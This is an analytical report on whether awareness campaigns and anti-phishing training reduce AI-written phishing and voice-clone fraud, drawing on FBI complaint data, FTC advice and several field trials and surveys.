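# Do Warnings About AI-Written Phishing and Voice-Clone Fraud Change What People Do?

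## What are people being warned about, and what would count as a warning working?

Impersonation fraud is an old crime in which a stranger pretends to be a bank, an employer, an official or a relative and persuades someone to hand over money, a password or access to an account. Since at least 2023, governments, banks and charities have run awareness campaigns that warn the public about fraudsters who use artificial intelligence (AI) to do this and explain how to avoid them. Two forms recur in these campaigns. In AI-written phishing, a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, writes fraudulent messages to obtain money, passwords or access. A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person, which fraudsters use in voice phishing, or fraud by phone call or voice message.

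Whether warning campaigns work depends on what they are expected to do, because a person can know that criminals clone voices and still wire money to a cloned voice.

### How the two frauds proceed

A fraudster using a language model for phishing first chooses a target. To steal from a company, the fraudster might pick a clerk in the accounts department and learn from the company's website and social media who the chief executive is and which suppliers the company pays. The fraudster then gives these details to a chat program and asks for an email in the executive's style. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), a yearly summary of victims' reports to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, chat programs can quickly produce official-sounding emails in an executive's name, with a phishing link or instructions to wire money.

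Scammers don't always ask for money or a password in their first message. In May 2025 the FBI described criminals who posed as senior US officials and built rapport through texts and AI-generated voice messages. Then they sent a malicious link on the pretext of moving the conversation to another messaging platform. The link gave them access to the target's account, and so to trusted contacts they could approach next. The FBI's update, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), traces this activity back to 2023 and lists officials' relatives and acquaintances among the targets.

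None of these steps needs AI. A language model's first effect is to reduce the time and effort that deception takes, as the FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) had already warned. An attempt is worthwhile when the chance of success, multiplied by the sum won, exceeds the cost of the attempt. A criminal who needs an hour to write a personal email can justify it only for a promising target, but one who needs seconds can write to everybody. The IC3 annual report notes that investment scammers use AI to generate thousands of conversations that look different to each prospective victim.

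The FBI warned in 2024 that AI tools can also correct the human errors that might otherwise give a fraud away. Advice to look for bad spelling and clumsy grammar is therefore much less useful, and people who learned it may trust a well-written message more than they should.

The cloned-voice emergency call is a variant of the "grandparent scam", in which a caller pretends to be a grandchild in trouble. The caller needs a recording of the voice, and a short clip from a video posted online is enough. In tests by McAfee, a company that sells protection against such fraud, three seconds of speech produced a clone with an 85% match to the speaker (Arshad, 2026, *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*). The software is easy to find. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, assessed six popular cloning products in 2025, and four let its researchers copy a voice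 from publicly available audio once they ticked a box to confirm that they had the right to do so.

*Examples of Family Emergency Scams*, a page of consumer advice from the US Federal Trade Commission, describes how a scam call usually goes. The caller uses names and places that the family has posted on social media, or guesses them. A supposed lawyer, police officer or doctor may join in to add authority. The caller says that the matter is urgent, that only the person who answered can help, and that nobody else in the family must know. The caller demands payment by wire transfer, cryptocurrency, payment app or gift card, all of which make the money hard to recover.

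Arshad describes one such call. A man phoned Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, and said a drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. He played a few seconds of what sounded like the daughter crying and apologising, then cut the voice off. He asked Del Mastro whether she was alone, ordered her not to speak and told her to leave the house at once. She followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. The fraud ended when she went to a grocery store to collect her daughter, didn't find her there and phoned her daughter, who had been at work all day.

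The cloned voice was heard for only a moment of those five hours, but the rest of the fraud depended on it as proof. Kimberly Hyun, who studies voice and persuasion at the University of Cincinnati, told Arshad that people drop their defences when a voice sounds like someone they know. A voice can have this effect without being cloned. In a comment on the FTC's March 2023 warning about voice cloning, one reader described the same trick being played on relatives about five years earlier. That would be before the 2019 fraud on a British energy company, which *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (Erukude, Marella and Veluru, 2026) lists as the first widely reported use of a cloned voice to extract a payment. Fear, a poor line and a few sobs can make a stranger sound like a grandson, so a victim's certainty that "it was his voice" is weak evidence that the caller used AI.

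### How much fraud involves AI

The FBI first counted AI-related fraud separately in its IC3 annual report on 2025 (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026). It received 22,364 such complaints, about 2% of all complaints to the centre that year. They involved losses of $893,346,472, about 4% of the $20.877 billion in total reported losses.

| Type of fraud | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | All losses of this type |
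|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $8,649 million |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | $3,047 million |
| Confidence and romance, including grandparent scams | 626 | $19.0 million | $929 million |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | $10.3 million | $216 million |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | $798 million |
| All AI-related complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | $20,877 million (all complaints) |

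Investment fraud, often with fake celebrity endorsements, makes up 71% of the AI-related losses. Many warnings feature emergency calls, but victims reported much smaller losses to these "distress" scams, a little over $5 million. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but bore 39% of the losses.

These totals could be too high or too low. The FBI labels any complaint that mentions artificial intelligence "AI Related", so a complaint about a worthless "AI trading" scheme could qualify even if no criminal used AI. Victims who never suspected that a language model wrote an email would not mention one. The FBI infers from the gap between AI-related and total investment losses that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. A survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which Arshad cites, found a higher share, with 12% of the scams respondents reported involving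 AI or a deepfake (a synthetic imitation of a real person), but it also depends on victims' impressions.

The figures are also a poor way to judge campaigns. The FBI has no comparable count for earlier years, so they don't show a trend. Even once later counts are available, a successful campaign might push the number up, because people who have heard about voice clones are more likely to mention AI when they complain.

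### The warnings

The FTC's warning of March 2023 is a good example because it is short and later warnings have kept its main advice. It opens with a panicked call from a grandson who says he has wrecked a car and landed in jail, then explains that a scammer with a short audio clip and a cloning program could sound just like him. Its central instruction is "Don't trust the voice." The FTC tells readers to call the person who supposedly contacted them and check the story, adding, "Use a phone number you know is theirs." This is the call-back check, which means ending the contact and reaching the supposed caller on a number already known to be theirs. If the relative does not answer, the FTC advises trying another family member or friends. The warning ends by listing forms of payment that suggest a scam and giving an address for reports.

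More than three years later, the advice was much the same. CyberSec24's *FTC Warns Families About Grandkid Emergency Scams* (2026) reported that an FTC alert of November 2026 told families who get calls from supposed grandchildren to pause, verify and report. Huffman (2026), in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, passed on the alert and suggested that people can protect their money by placing a call themselves. Over the same period, scammers have impersonated a wider range of voices. Markovic (2026), in *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*, reported that the FBI warned in October 2026 of scammers who cloned the voices of candidates in the US midterm elections.

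All of these are advance warnings, which reach people before any scam attempt. People have to remember them when one comes, perhaps years later and while terrified. The advantage of advance warnings is that a government can publish one to the whole country at little cost.

Training takes more effort and teaches people more. An employer or a charity explains to a group how a fraud works and often lets them practise on examples. Many companies send staff simulated phishing emails, and some use embedded training, which shows a lesson to employees who have just clicked on one. Because training comes before the real attack, it too relies on memory, though practice may help people remember.

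A point-of-risk warning appears during a suspicious message, call or payment, such as a banner above an email, an alert on a phone while a stranger is talking, or a question from a bank before it releases a transfer. People do not have to remember anything, but whoever issues the warning must recognise the suspicious moment without interrupting too many innocent ones. The payment stage matters especially in authorised payment fraud, in which the victim is deceived into making the payment personally, because the bank sees a genuine customer with the right password. Del Mastro sent money from several places, and a clerk or an on-screen warning might have stopped her at each transfer, but by then a caller was on the phone telling her what to do.

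### The ladder of outcomes

Researchers can look for the effect of a warning at six points, which form a rough ladder:

1. Having heard of the risk: a person knows that criminals can clone voices.
2. Knowledge: the person knows how the fraud works and what to do about it.
3. Intention: the person plans to do it, and says so when asked.
4. Telling real from fake: the person can separate fraudulent messages or voices from genuine ones.
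5. Compliance: the person does, or refuses to do, what the scammer asks, such as clicking, giving a code or paying.
6. Money lost.

A ten-minute survey can measure whether people have heard of the risk, what they know about it and what they intend to do, and a test with recordings can measure whether they can tell real from fake. Compliance is harder to measure because researchers may not defraud people to see whether they resist. Instead, they use simulated attacks, or survey experiments in which people hear an AI voice make a request and say what they would do. Measuring losses requires bank or police records, which have the same reporting gaps as the FBI's figures. Much therefore depends on whether gains in awareness, knowledge, intention or detection lead to less compliance and smaller losses, and there are reasons at every step why they may not.

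People can hear about a risk and still understand very little about it. One reader thanked the FTC for its warning about voice clones and asked, in the same comment, what AI stands for. What people know can also be wrong or out of date. Other readers recommended asking the caller for a parent's first name, until someone replied that scammers may find such facts on social media. The same objection applies to the FTC's suggestion that people who feel uncomfortable hanging up ask questions such as what kind of dog the relative has, since many families share that publicly.

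People who know about voice cloning may still not plan to follow a warning, because they believe the advice is for others. A mother may accept that cloning exists but feel sure she would recognize her own daughter. Even people who intend to follow the advice may fail to do so during a call, because the caller tries to keep them from thinking by demanding that they act quickly and forbidding them to consult their family.

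Telling real from fake is an odd measure of whether a warning works, because people can fail at it and stay safe, or succeed and still be robbed. A grandfather who can't hear any difference between his grandson and a clone loses nothing if he always rings his grandson back. In Hong Kong in 2024, a finance worker at the engineering firm Arup suspected a phishing attempt, as Arshad recounts, but put the doubt aside when colleagues appeared on a video call, looking and sounding as they should. The colleagues were all fakes, and the worker paid out HK$200 million (about $25.6 million).

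Even if fewer people comply with fraudulent requests, the total amount lost may not fall, because losses are very uneven. Of the 201,266 people aged 60 and over who complained to the FBI's centre in 2025, 12,444 (6%) lost more than $100,000 each, and together they must account for at least 16% of that group's losses. A campaign that prevented many small payments but none of these large ones would greatly reduce the number of victims while doing little to reduce the money lost. Criminals can also switch to targeting people who have not learned to refuse.

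### Accuracy and suspicion

Telling real from fake needs a more careful measure than the share of fakes that people catch, because somebody who calls everything fake will catch them all. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study such judgements, separates two quantities. Let H be the share of fakes that people call fake, and F the share of genuine items that they wrongly call fake. Then

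d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Discrimination, d′, measures how well people tell fraudulent or synthetic items from genuine ones, and is zero when they can't tell them apart. Response bias, c, measures how readily people call items suspicious, whether or not they are genuine. It is positive when people are reluctant to do so and negative when they are eager.

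The formulas follow from a simple model in which each voice or message arouses some degree of suspicion. Suspicion follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −d′/2 for genuine items and +d′/2 for fakes. A person calls an item fake when it arouses more suspicion than a threshold, c. If H is the share of fakes above the threshold and F is the share of genuine items above it, then z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives z(H) − z(F) = d′, and adding them gives z(H) + z(F) = −2c.

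In a hypothetical test, people hear a mix of cloned and real voices and call 30% of each kind fake. After reading a warning about AI, they call 60% of each kind fake.

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.52 |
| After the warning | 60% | 60% | 0 | −0.25 |
| If only H had risen | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |

The warning makes people more suspicious but no more accurate, since d′ stays at 0 while c falls from 0.52 to −0.25. A researcher who tested people only on clones would miss this and report that the warning had doubled detection. If the warning had taught people something about how clones sound, H would have risen without F, as in the last row.

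Greater suspicion can still be useful, depending on what people do with it. If they hang up on a grandson who really is in the hospital, a fall in c does harm, and the harm could be widespread because genuine calls far outnumber fraudulent ones. If they call back instead, they can tell whether the call was genuine without having to judge the voice. Suppose that calling back costs $5 worth of time and trouble and that the fraud would take $5,400, as it did from Del Mastro. Calling back is then worthwhile if as few as one in about a thousand such calls is fraudulent. The FTC's advice, "Don't trust the voice," makes sense on these terms. It asks people to stop relying on their hearing altogether when a caller wants money, so testing how well they recognize clones would not show whether the advice works.

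### What a person needs in order to act

Ringing back is a behaviour, and researchers who design campaigns often analyse behaviour with COM-B, a model that Susan Michie, Maartje van Stralen and Robert West published in 2011. In COM-B, a behaviour occurs only when a person has the capability, opportunity and motivation at the same time. For a call-back check, capability means knowing that the check exists and remembering it while frightened. Opportunity means having the relative's number to hand, a way to end or pause the call, and somebody else to ask, or a code word agreed in advance. Motivation includes both the considered belief that checking is worthwhile and the immediate pull of fear and love, which may discourage checking when a daughter seems to be crying on the line. The man who rang Del Mastro weakened all three. He frightened her, which makes the check harder to remember. He forbade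 her to speak and sent her out of the house, away from anyone who might have suggested a phone call. He also made delay seem dangerous to her child. An advance warning such as the FTC's mainly supplies the knowledge that the check exists.

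## Have public awareness campaigns reduced fraud?

Bada, Sasse and Nurse (2019, first presented in 2015) argue in *Cyber Security Awareness Campaigns* that telling people about a risk, as campaigns like the FTC's do, is rarely enough to get them to avoid it. People must also accept that the advice applies to them, understand how to respond, and be willing to do so despite other demands on their attention.

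### The case against awareness alone

Awareness campaigns can fail for several reasons. People may find a poster of a hacker at a keyboard funny or irrelevant. Experts often give complicated or ambiguous advice, so people who seem unmotivated are sometimes unable to follow it. Telling people to "use strong passwords" gives them work that software makers should have done. Constant vigilance is also tiring, and people come to see security as an obstacle to what they are trying to do.

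Bada and colleagues are particularly doubtful about campaigns that rely on fear. They draw on protection motivation theory, in which people respond to a warning by judging how serious the threat is and whether they can deal with it. A campaign that frightens people without giving them confidence in a remedy may lead them to deny the danger. Bada and colleagues recommend simple, consistent rules that people can follow, with feedback and continued training.

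The argument is plausible, but it comes from psychological theory and earlier literature. Bada and colleagues did not measure the effect of any campaign. They point out that major attacks continue despite official advice, but attacks would also continue if campaigns had prevented a third of them. They also cite the observation that people answer awareness questions correctly and then behave differently. That is a good reason not to treat a quiz score as proof that a campaign worked, but it doesn't show that knowledge has no effect.

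Bada and Nurse (2026) returned to the subject in *Cyber security awareness campaigns in the age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which examines national campaigns from 2015 to 2025 in five regions of the world. They sorted the campaign materials into recurring themes and found that campaigns still relied on fear and large amounts of information, and that their calls to action were inconsistent. They expect campaigns to keep failing in familiar ways unless designers take more account of what drives behaviour and of the practical constraints people face.

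Poor coordination may explain some of the inconsistency. In *Why Do National Cybersecurity Awareness Programmes Often Fail?*, Nagyfejeo and Solms (2020) observed in reviews of individual countries that different organisations often run campaigns separately and without adequate resources. In Britain, the Payments Strategy Forum, which worked on improving the country's payment systems, listed about ten bodies giving fraud advice in *Financial Crime Customer Education and Awareness* (2017) and called for less duplication. As a result of such overlap, someone on the phone to a cloned voice could half-remember three different instructions: ask a personal question, ask for the code word, or hang up and ring back.

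### What the campaigns contain

In *What (if any) behaviour change techniques do government-led cybersecurity awareness campaigns use?*, Van Steen, Norris and colleagues (2020) examined materials from 17 government-sponsored campaigns, which they gathered through three web searches between January 2017 and December 2019. Two specialists independently checked the websites, posters and videos against a standard list of 93 behaviour-change techniques, the specific parts of a campaign meant to change what people do. They found only 13 of the 93, and no campaign used more than seven.

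Of the 17 campaigns, 15 gave instructions and 14 described the social or emotional consequences of poor security. Other techniques were rare. Two campaigns helped people plan when and how they would act, one demonstrated the behaviour, and one used prompts or cues. None had people rehearse the behaviour. All 17 set out to educate, but none tried to make secure behaviour easier by giving people better means or removing obstacles. The specialists also recorded persuasion in nine campaigns, but this figure is unreliable because they agreed poorly about what counted as persuasion (0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

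This coding and Bada and Nurse's retrospective both describe campaign materials and don't measure fraud. The number of techniques a campaign uses doesn't show whether it works, since even one could be enough if many people hear good advice. Van Steen and colleagues write that there is no evidence that merely raising awareness changes behaviour, but almost no one had published a test. They found published measures of effectiveness for only two campaigns, both American, and these covered things like reach, website visits and partnerships with companies. They found none for Australia's Stay Smart Online or Singapore's Cyber Tips 4 You, which were among the 17.

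### One bank's message and 247 victims

*Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) counted fraud victims at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 5% of the national market. In late September 2020 the bank sent clients over 40 a short message through its online banking portal, warning them about criminals who phoned customers pretending to be from the bank, the tax authorities or the police. If a caller asked for their social security number or the code to NemID, the Danish login for banking and public services, the bank told clients to "immediately terminate the call and contact us" on a number it supplied.

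This is a call-back check, so unclear instructions can't explain a poor result. But it may be a problem that the warning comes from the bank. One of the bank's anti-fraud experts told the researchers it was odd for a bank to tell people not to trust callers from their bank. A client who trusts the bank enough to take its advice may also trust a fraudster who claims to work there.

The researchers collected every fraud case involving more than 1,000 kroner (about $150) among the bank's private clients in the six months before the message and the six months after it. If a client had several cases, they kept only the first one registered. There were 247 victims, 149 of them of voice phishing, the kind of fraud the message described. The researchers compared the victims with a random sample of 1,200 other clients.

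They then looked for an effect in two ways. The first method, difference-in-differences, compares how fraud changed among clients who received the message with how it changed among those who did not:

effect = (warned after − warned before) − (unwarned after − unwarned before)

The subtraction removes influences that were the same for everybody, possibly including the pandemic, provided that fraud in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the message. The other method, regression discontinuity, compares clients on either side of the age limit. A client of 41 is much like a client of 39 except for having received the message, so a sudden drop in fraud at 40 would suggest that the message worked. About 9% of the clients were younger people who received the message or older people who did not, and the researchers adjusted for them.

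Neither method showed a significant effect. This held when the researchers controlled for age, sex, having a partner, savings, place of residence and education. It also held when they shortened the period to three months on each side, and when they left out romance fraud and purchases that never arrived. The average loss per case did not change significantly either.

There is a problem with the main results. The researchers meant to weight the 1,200 comparison clients so that they stood for the bank's whole customer base. In the published tables, however, the simplest model puts the chance that an unwarned client was a fraud victim before the message at 1.00, or near certainty. Fraud is rare, so the weights appear to have worked in reverse. The unweighted models in an appendix avoid this problem, and they too show no significant effect. Their coefficients, together with the sample sizes,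 imply roughly these numbers of victims:

| | Six months before | Six months after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients who received the message | 83 | 116 | +40% |
| Clients who did not | 19 | 29 | +53% |

Fraud rose in both groups, but slightly less among the warned clients. The ratio of the two increases is 1.40 / 1.53, or about 0.92, which would mean the message reduced fraud by 8%. But there were only 48 victims among the unwarned clients, so this estimate is very uncertain. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(1/83 + 1/116 + 1/19 + 1/29), or about 0.33, so the 95% interval runs from a 52% reduction in fraud to a 74% increase. The discontinuity test was based on even less data, with 37 victims aged between 23 and 57. The study could easily have failed to detect an effect even if the message had prevented a third of frauds.

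Jensen and colleagues also had no record of who opened the message. Suppose that 30% of clients read it and that it prevented half of the frauds they would otherwise have suffered. Fraud among everyone who was sent the message would fall by 15% (0.3 × 0.5), a change the study had almost no chance of detecting. The null result is therefore weak evidence about how the advice affects people who have read and understood it. Small trials in which people certainly received a warning have had better results, and Jensen and colleagues suggest that attention may explain the difference.

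The study's data do not establish its conclusion that the campaign had little effect. But a bank deciding whether to send such a message needs to know its effect across all recipients, including those who ignore it, and the study gives no reason to expect a large one.

Clients with a partner were less likely to be victims in nearly all of the difference-in-differences models. Jensen and colleagues suggest this may be because these clients talk to their partners before acting. That would fit COM-B's idea that people need an opportunity to check, but nobody recorded whether the conversations took place.

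### What people know and what has happened to them

Surveys reach many more people than the Spar Nord study, and some of their results seem to show that knowing about scams does little to protect people. In January 2026 AARP, a US organisation for older people, commissioned a survey of 1,696 adults of all ages. Of these, 82% recognised a request to settle an urgent matter with gift cards as a scam, 64% were confident they could spot AI-driven scams, and 38% said they had experienced fraud. AARP concluded that education is important but not enough.

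That may be right, but these percentages can't show that knowledge is useless. The overall share who have experienced fraud would be the 38% that AARP found if people who recognise the gift-card tactic and people who don't had been defrauded equally often. It would also be about 38% if the rates were 34% among those who recognise the tactic and 56% among those who don't (0.82 × 34% + 0.18 × 56%). To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know how often each group had been defrauded.

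Even with that breakdown, it would matter whether people learned about the tactic before or after they were defrauded. Somebody who lost money to a gift-card scam in 2019 probably recognises the tactic in 2026 because of it, so victims could be better informed than everyone else. The 38% also covers all fraud, including kinds that knowing about gift cards would not prevent, and it doesn't count people who recognised a scam and hung up.

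The 64% figure measures confidence, not skill, and AARP warns that such confidence may give people a false sense of security. Respondents' knowledge was patchy. Two-thirds knew that a demand for bitcoin to deal with an urgent matter is a scam, but only 19% could identify a cryptocurrency ATM, which a victim might use to make that payment.

### What official evaluations have measured

Governments, banks and charities have the budgets to find out more, but they have mostly counted how many people a campaign reached or asked what people intended to do. In June 2022, the charity Citizens Advice ran a two-week British campaign to reduce the risk and impact of scams by raising awareness and encouraging people to change their behaviour. Its *Scams Awareness Fortnight 2022 Evaluation* (2022) reports on news and social media coverage, the involvement of members of parliament and a survey of partner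 organisations. An older campaign in Australia and New Zealand distributed 282,000 flyers and 2,600 posters in a month. Jensen and colleagues summarise a 2008 evaluation, which found that the campaign raised awareness and led to more reports of fraud, but the evaluators did little to establish whether fraud itself fell.

Britain's banks launched Take Five to Stop Fraud in September 2016 to encourage people to stop and think. After the first phase, the PSF reported that 27% of people recalled the campaign and 65% said they would behave differently after exposure to it. These figures measure memory and stated intention. More recent figures on what people do are less encouraging. The Independent reported a Take Five survey of how people protect themselves from fraud. Of those who take steps to do so, 39% said they take time to stop and think, 27% challenge requests and 9% check requests with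 someone they trust. UK Finance, the trade body that runs Take Five, based these figures on an April 2025 poll of 2,000 adults.

Without a comparable figure from before 2016, or from people who never saw the campaign, nobody can tell whether nearly nine years of campaigning raised the figure to 39% or made no difference. Take Five to Stop Fraud says advice fails because many people know criminals' tactics but find the signs hard to spot when they are distracted.

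The UK government set more definite goals for its own campaign. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, launched Stop! Think Fraud on 12 February 2024 and forecast in *Major campaign to fight fraud launched* that 95% of UK adults would see it. The campaign aims to get more people to pause over suspicious messages, check whether they are genuine and use two-step verification, according to the Home Office's *Partner resource portal*. In an April 2024 blog post, Modern Civil Service's *Stop! Think Fraud*, the government promised to evaluate changes in attitudes and behaviour.

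*A good start with a missed landing*, a blog post from BioCatch, which sells fraud-detection technology to banks, reports that the campaign reached 96% of its audience and that 65% remembered it when prompted. In behavioural experiments, people who had seen the campaign's material were 27% less likely to fall victim to a scam immediately afterwards, and 8% less likely six weeks later.

If BioCatch's summary is accurate, these are among the most encouraging results for any national campaign. However, the "victims" were presumably people who fell for a simulated scam. Participants in an experiment also look at the material they are given, while much of the 96% may have only half-noticed an advertisement. Even among the participants, more than two-thirds of the benefit disappeared within six weeks. BioCatch infers that the whole population would need to see the campaign about every four weeks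 to sustain its effect, but the company has a commercial interest in concluding that banks need something stronger than advice.

BioCatch also reports that people who recognised the campaign were more likely to say they stop and think about suspicious messages. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because people who are already wary of fraud are probably more likely to notice and remember a campaign about it.

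National crime figures don't show whether Stop! Think Fraud worked either. The government's 2023 strategy, which included the campaign, set a target of cutting fraud by 10% from its 2019 level by December 2024, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office. The Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026-2029* (2026) gives an estimate of more than 4 million frauds against individuals in England and Wales in the year to September 2025, and reports that bank and credit account fraud rose by 36% in two years. But the Home Office classes that type as unauthorised fraud, in which criminals use an account without the owner's agreement, whereas the campaign concentrates on authorised payment fraud, so the rise is little evidence of whether it worked. The campaign also ran nationwide, so there was no region without it to use as a comparison. A ministerial statement to Parliament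 in March 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), nonetheless refers to the campaign's "success", and the Home Office is extending it to more types of fraud.

The same strategy describes a local campaign that did measure offences and losses. From February to April 2025, London's Metropolitan Police ran Operation Callback against courier fraud, in which a caller typically poses as a police officer or bank employee and sends someone to collect the victim's cash or cards. Officers concentrated on the boroughs of Bromley, Croydon and Sutton. The police distributed 115,000 leaflets, gave 40 talks to nearly 2,000 people and installed 50 call-blocking devices. All the attendees they surveyed pledged to change their behaviour. In the focus area, offences that led to a loss fell by 50% and the money lost fell by 67%.

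A halving of actual offences is much stronger evidence than a pledge, but the Home Office describes no comparison area. Police choose hotspots because fraud there is unusually high, and unusually high figures tend to fall even without intervention. A courier gang may also have moved elsewhere or been arrested. Even if Operation Callback caused the whole reduction, the leaflets may have contributed less than the face-to-face visits or the call blockers.

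Random assignment would deal with the first two of these problems. In a trial described in the College of Policing's *Fraud victim crime prevention RCT*, police randomly assign fraud victims to receive either the standard letter or advice in another form, such as a website, a recorded video or a phone call. The trial measures whether victims say they have taken steps to protect themselves and whether they are defrauded again within 12 months. Because the comparison group still gets a letter, the trial can compare ways of giving advice, but it can't show how much any of them improves on giving no advice.

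## Does anti-phishing training at work reduce clicks?

Large employers can test anti-phishing training with randomised experiments, which national fraud campaigns have mostly lacked. They can send staff fake phishing emails, choose at random who gets a lesson, and record who clicks the link. These trials measure real behaviour because the emails arrive during ordinary work and employees don't know which ones are tests. But clicking is only the first step in complying with a scam, and the trials don't measure money lost.

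### Ten fake emails at a hospital system

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a Californian medical centre. The trial ran eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing between January and October 2023. Each month, employees received one of ten fake emails and failed the test if they clicked its link.

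The hospital had randomly assigned everyone to one of five groups for the whole trial. People in the control group who clicked saw an ordinary "page not found" error. People who clicked in the other four groups saw embedded training. One group got a page of general tips, and another got a question-and-answer exercise. The remaining two got versions of the tips or the exercise that pointed out the warning signs in the email they had just fallen for.

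On a simple average over the ten emails, 13.76% of the control group clicked, against 12.04% of the trained groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. Chance is an unlikely explanation. After adjusting for the email, the month and each person's earlier failures, Ho and colleagues estimate that training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5%, with a 95% interval from 5% to 14%. The choice of email mattered far more:

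| Subject of the fake email | Control group | Trained groups (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| All ten emails | 13.8% | 12.0% |

Training cut clicks on the login email by two-thirds but had almost no effect on clicks on the vacation email. Topic alone does not explain why some emails get more clicks. Two of the ten emails concerned staff benefits, and 7.6% of recipients clicked on the one about open enrolment, compared with 30.8% for the one about vacation policy.

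A gap of 1.7 points does little to protect an organisation if an attacker needs only one person to click. If 20 colleagues receive the same email and decide independently, the chance that at least one of them clicks is about 95% without training and 92% with it. About 10% of employees clicked in the first month, but by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided all seven earlier emails.

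As with the Spar Nord message, the result measures the effect of running a programme, which is smaller than the effect of reading a lesson. Only people who click see embedded training, so in a typical round about nine employees in ten saw no lesson. Those who did see one closed it immediately between 37% and 51% of the time, depending on the type of lesson. Over half of all sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed 24% of them. Completion was 23% for first lessons and 24% for later ones, so people weren't tiring of the lessons.

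UC San Diego Health also requires every employee to take an online security course once a year. People who had just taken it clicked about as often as people who had last taken it more than a year earlier. The odds of clicking were only 0.2% lower for each additional 30 days since the course (P = 0.06), the opposite of what we would expect if the training helped and then wore off. The study had no group that had never taken the course, so it can't rule out a benefit that lasts for years. That would be surprising, though, because earlier studies that Ho and colleagues cite found that improvements on security tests disappeared within months.

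### Did the lessons help people who finished them?

The trial's most hopeful result is that the minority who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than people who received such a lesson but didn't finish it. If the lesson caused the difference, employers could reduce clicks by getting everyone to finish.

However, the hospital did not randomly assign who finished the exercise. People who answer every question when they could close the page are probably more conscientious, less rushed or more interested in security than people who leave. Any of these differences could make them less likely to click a phishing link next month, even if the lesson taught them nothing.

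Ho and colleagues offer an argument against this explanation. If careful people were simply more likely to finish, then people who finished the static pages should also have clicked less than those who left early. Instead, their odds of clicking were 6% higher, a difference that could easily be chance. But people could finish a static page by scrolling to the button at the end, whereas the exercise made them answer every question first, and fewer of them finished it. Finishing the exercise may therefore have been a stricter test of conscientiousness. Ho and colleagues accept that selection could still explain the result.

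The randomised part of the trial can't settle whether completing interactive training reduces clicks. The interactive groups clicked on 12.0% of emails and the static groups on 12.1%. But participants completed only about a fifth of interactive sessions, so even a real 19% benefit for those who finished would hardly have changed the whole group's average.

Selection can also make training look harmful. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 staff at an American university between 2016 and 2020. Of the employees who clicked on one email, and so saw a lesson, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who had not clicked. The people who saw the lesson were those who tended to click anyway, so this gap doesn't show that the lesson doubled the risk.

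Hydari and colleagues adjusted for each person's history and for stable differences between people. They attribute between 1.4 and 7.1 points of the 11-point gap to the experience of clicking and seeing the lesson. They can't separate the click from the lesson, because everyone who clicked was shown one. They also found that employees who engaged with the lesson went on clicking more persistently than those who dismissed it, the opposite of the result for interactive training in San Diego. They suggest that a mistake without consequences may embolden people. The persistent clicking largely disappeared after lessons that urged people to report suspicious emails or appealed to emotion. But each lesson accompanied only one of the 17 emails, so the effect of its design is hard to separate from the circumstances in which it was used.

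### A trial in which employees had to finish the course

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports a second randomised trial, with 12,511 employees of a US financial technology company. The course was compulsory, which avoids much of the problem of unread lessons. One group watched videos about phishing and took a quiz. Another did the same, then practised picking out suspicious features in sample emails. A small control group took the course only after the trial. Everyone received one simulated phishing email within three months of the training.

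| Group | People | Clicked | Reported the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training beforehand | 462 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Videos and quiz | 6,023 | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| Videos, quiz and exercises | 6,026 | 10.4% | 9.9% |

The differences are not significant for clicks (p = 0.450) or for reports (p = 0.417). However, the control group is too small to support a conclusion as strong as the title's. About 45 of its 462 members clicked, a rate 0.7 points below that of the trained groups, but the 95% interval for the effect of training runs from a reduction of about 2 points to an increase of about 3.5. The trial is therefore consistent with a benefit of 1.7 points like the one in San Diego, but it makes a large benefit unlikely.

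The comparison between the two trained groups is much more precise, and it helps show whether interactive lessons work. If finishing an exercise cut the odds of clicking by 19%, the group that practised should have clicked on a little under 9% of the emails. It clicked on 10.4%, against 10.6% for the group that only watched videos and took the quiz, with a margin of error of about 1.1 points. This suggests that much of the advantage in San Diego came from differences between the people who finished the lessons and those who didn't. The trials are not exactly equivalent, because the exercises at the financial firm came before the test, while the lessons in San Diego came right after a mistake.

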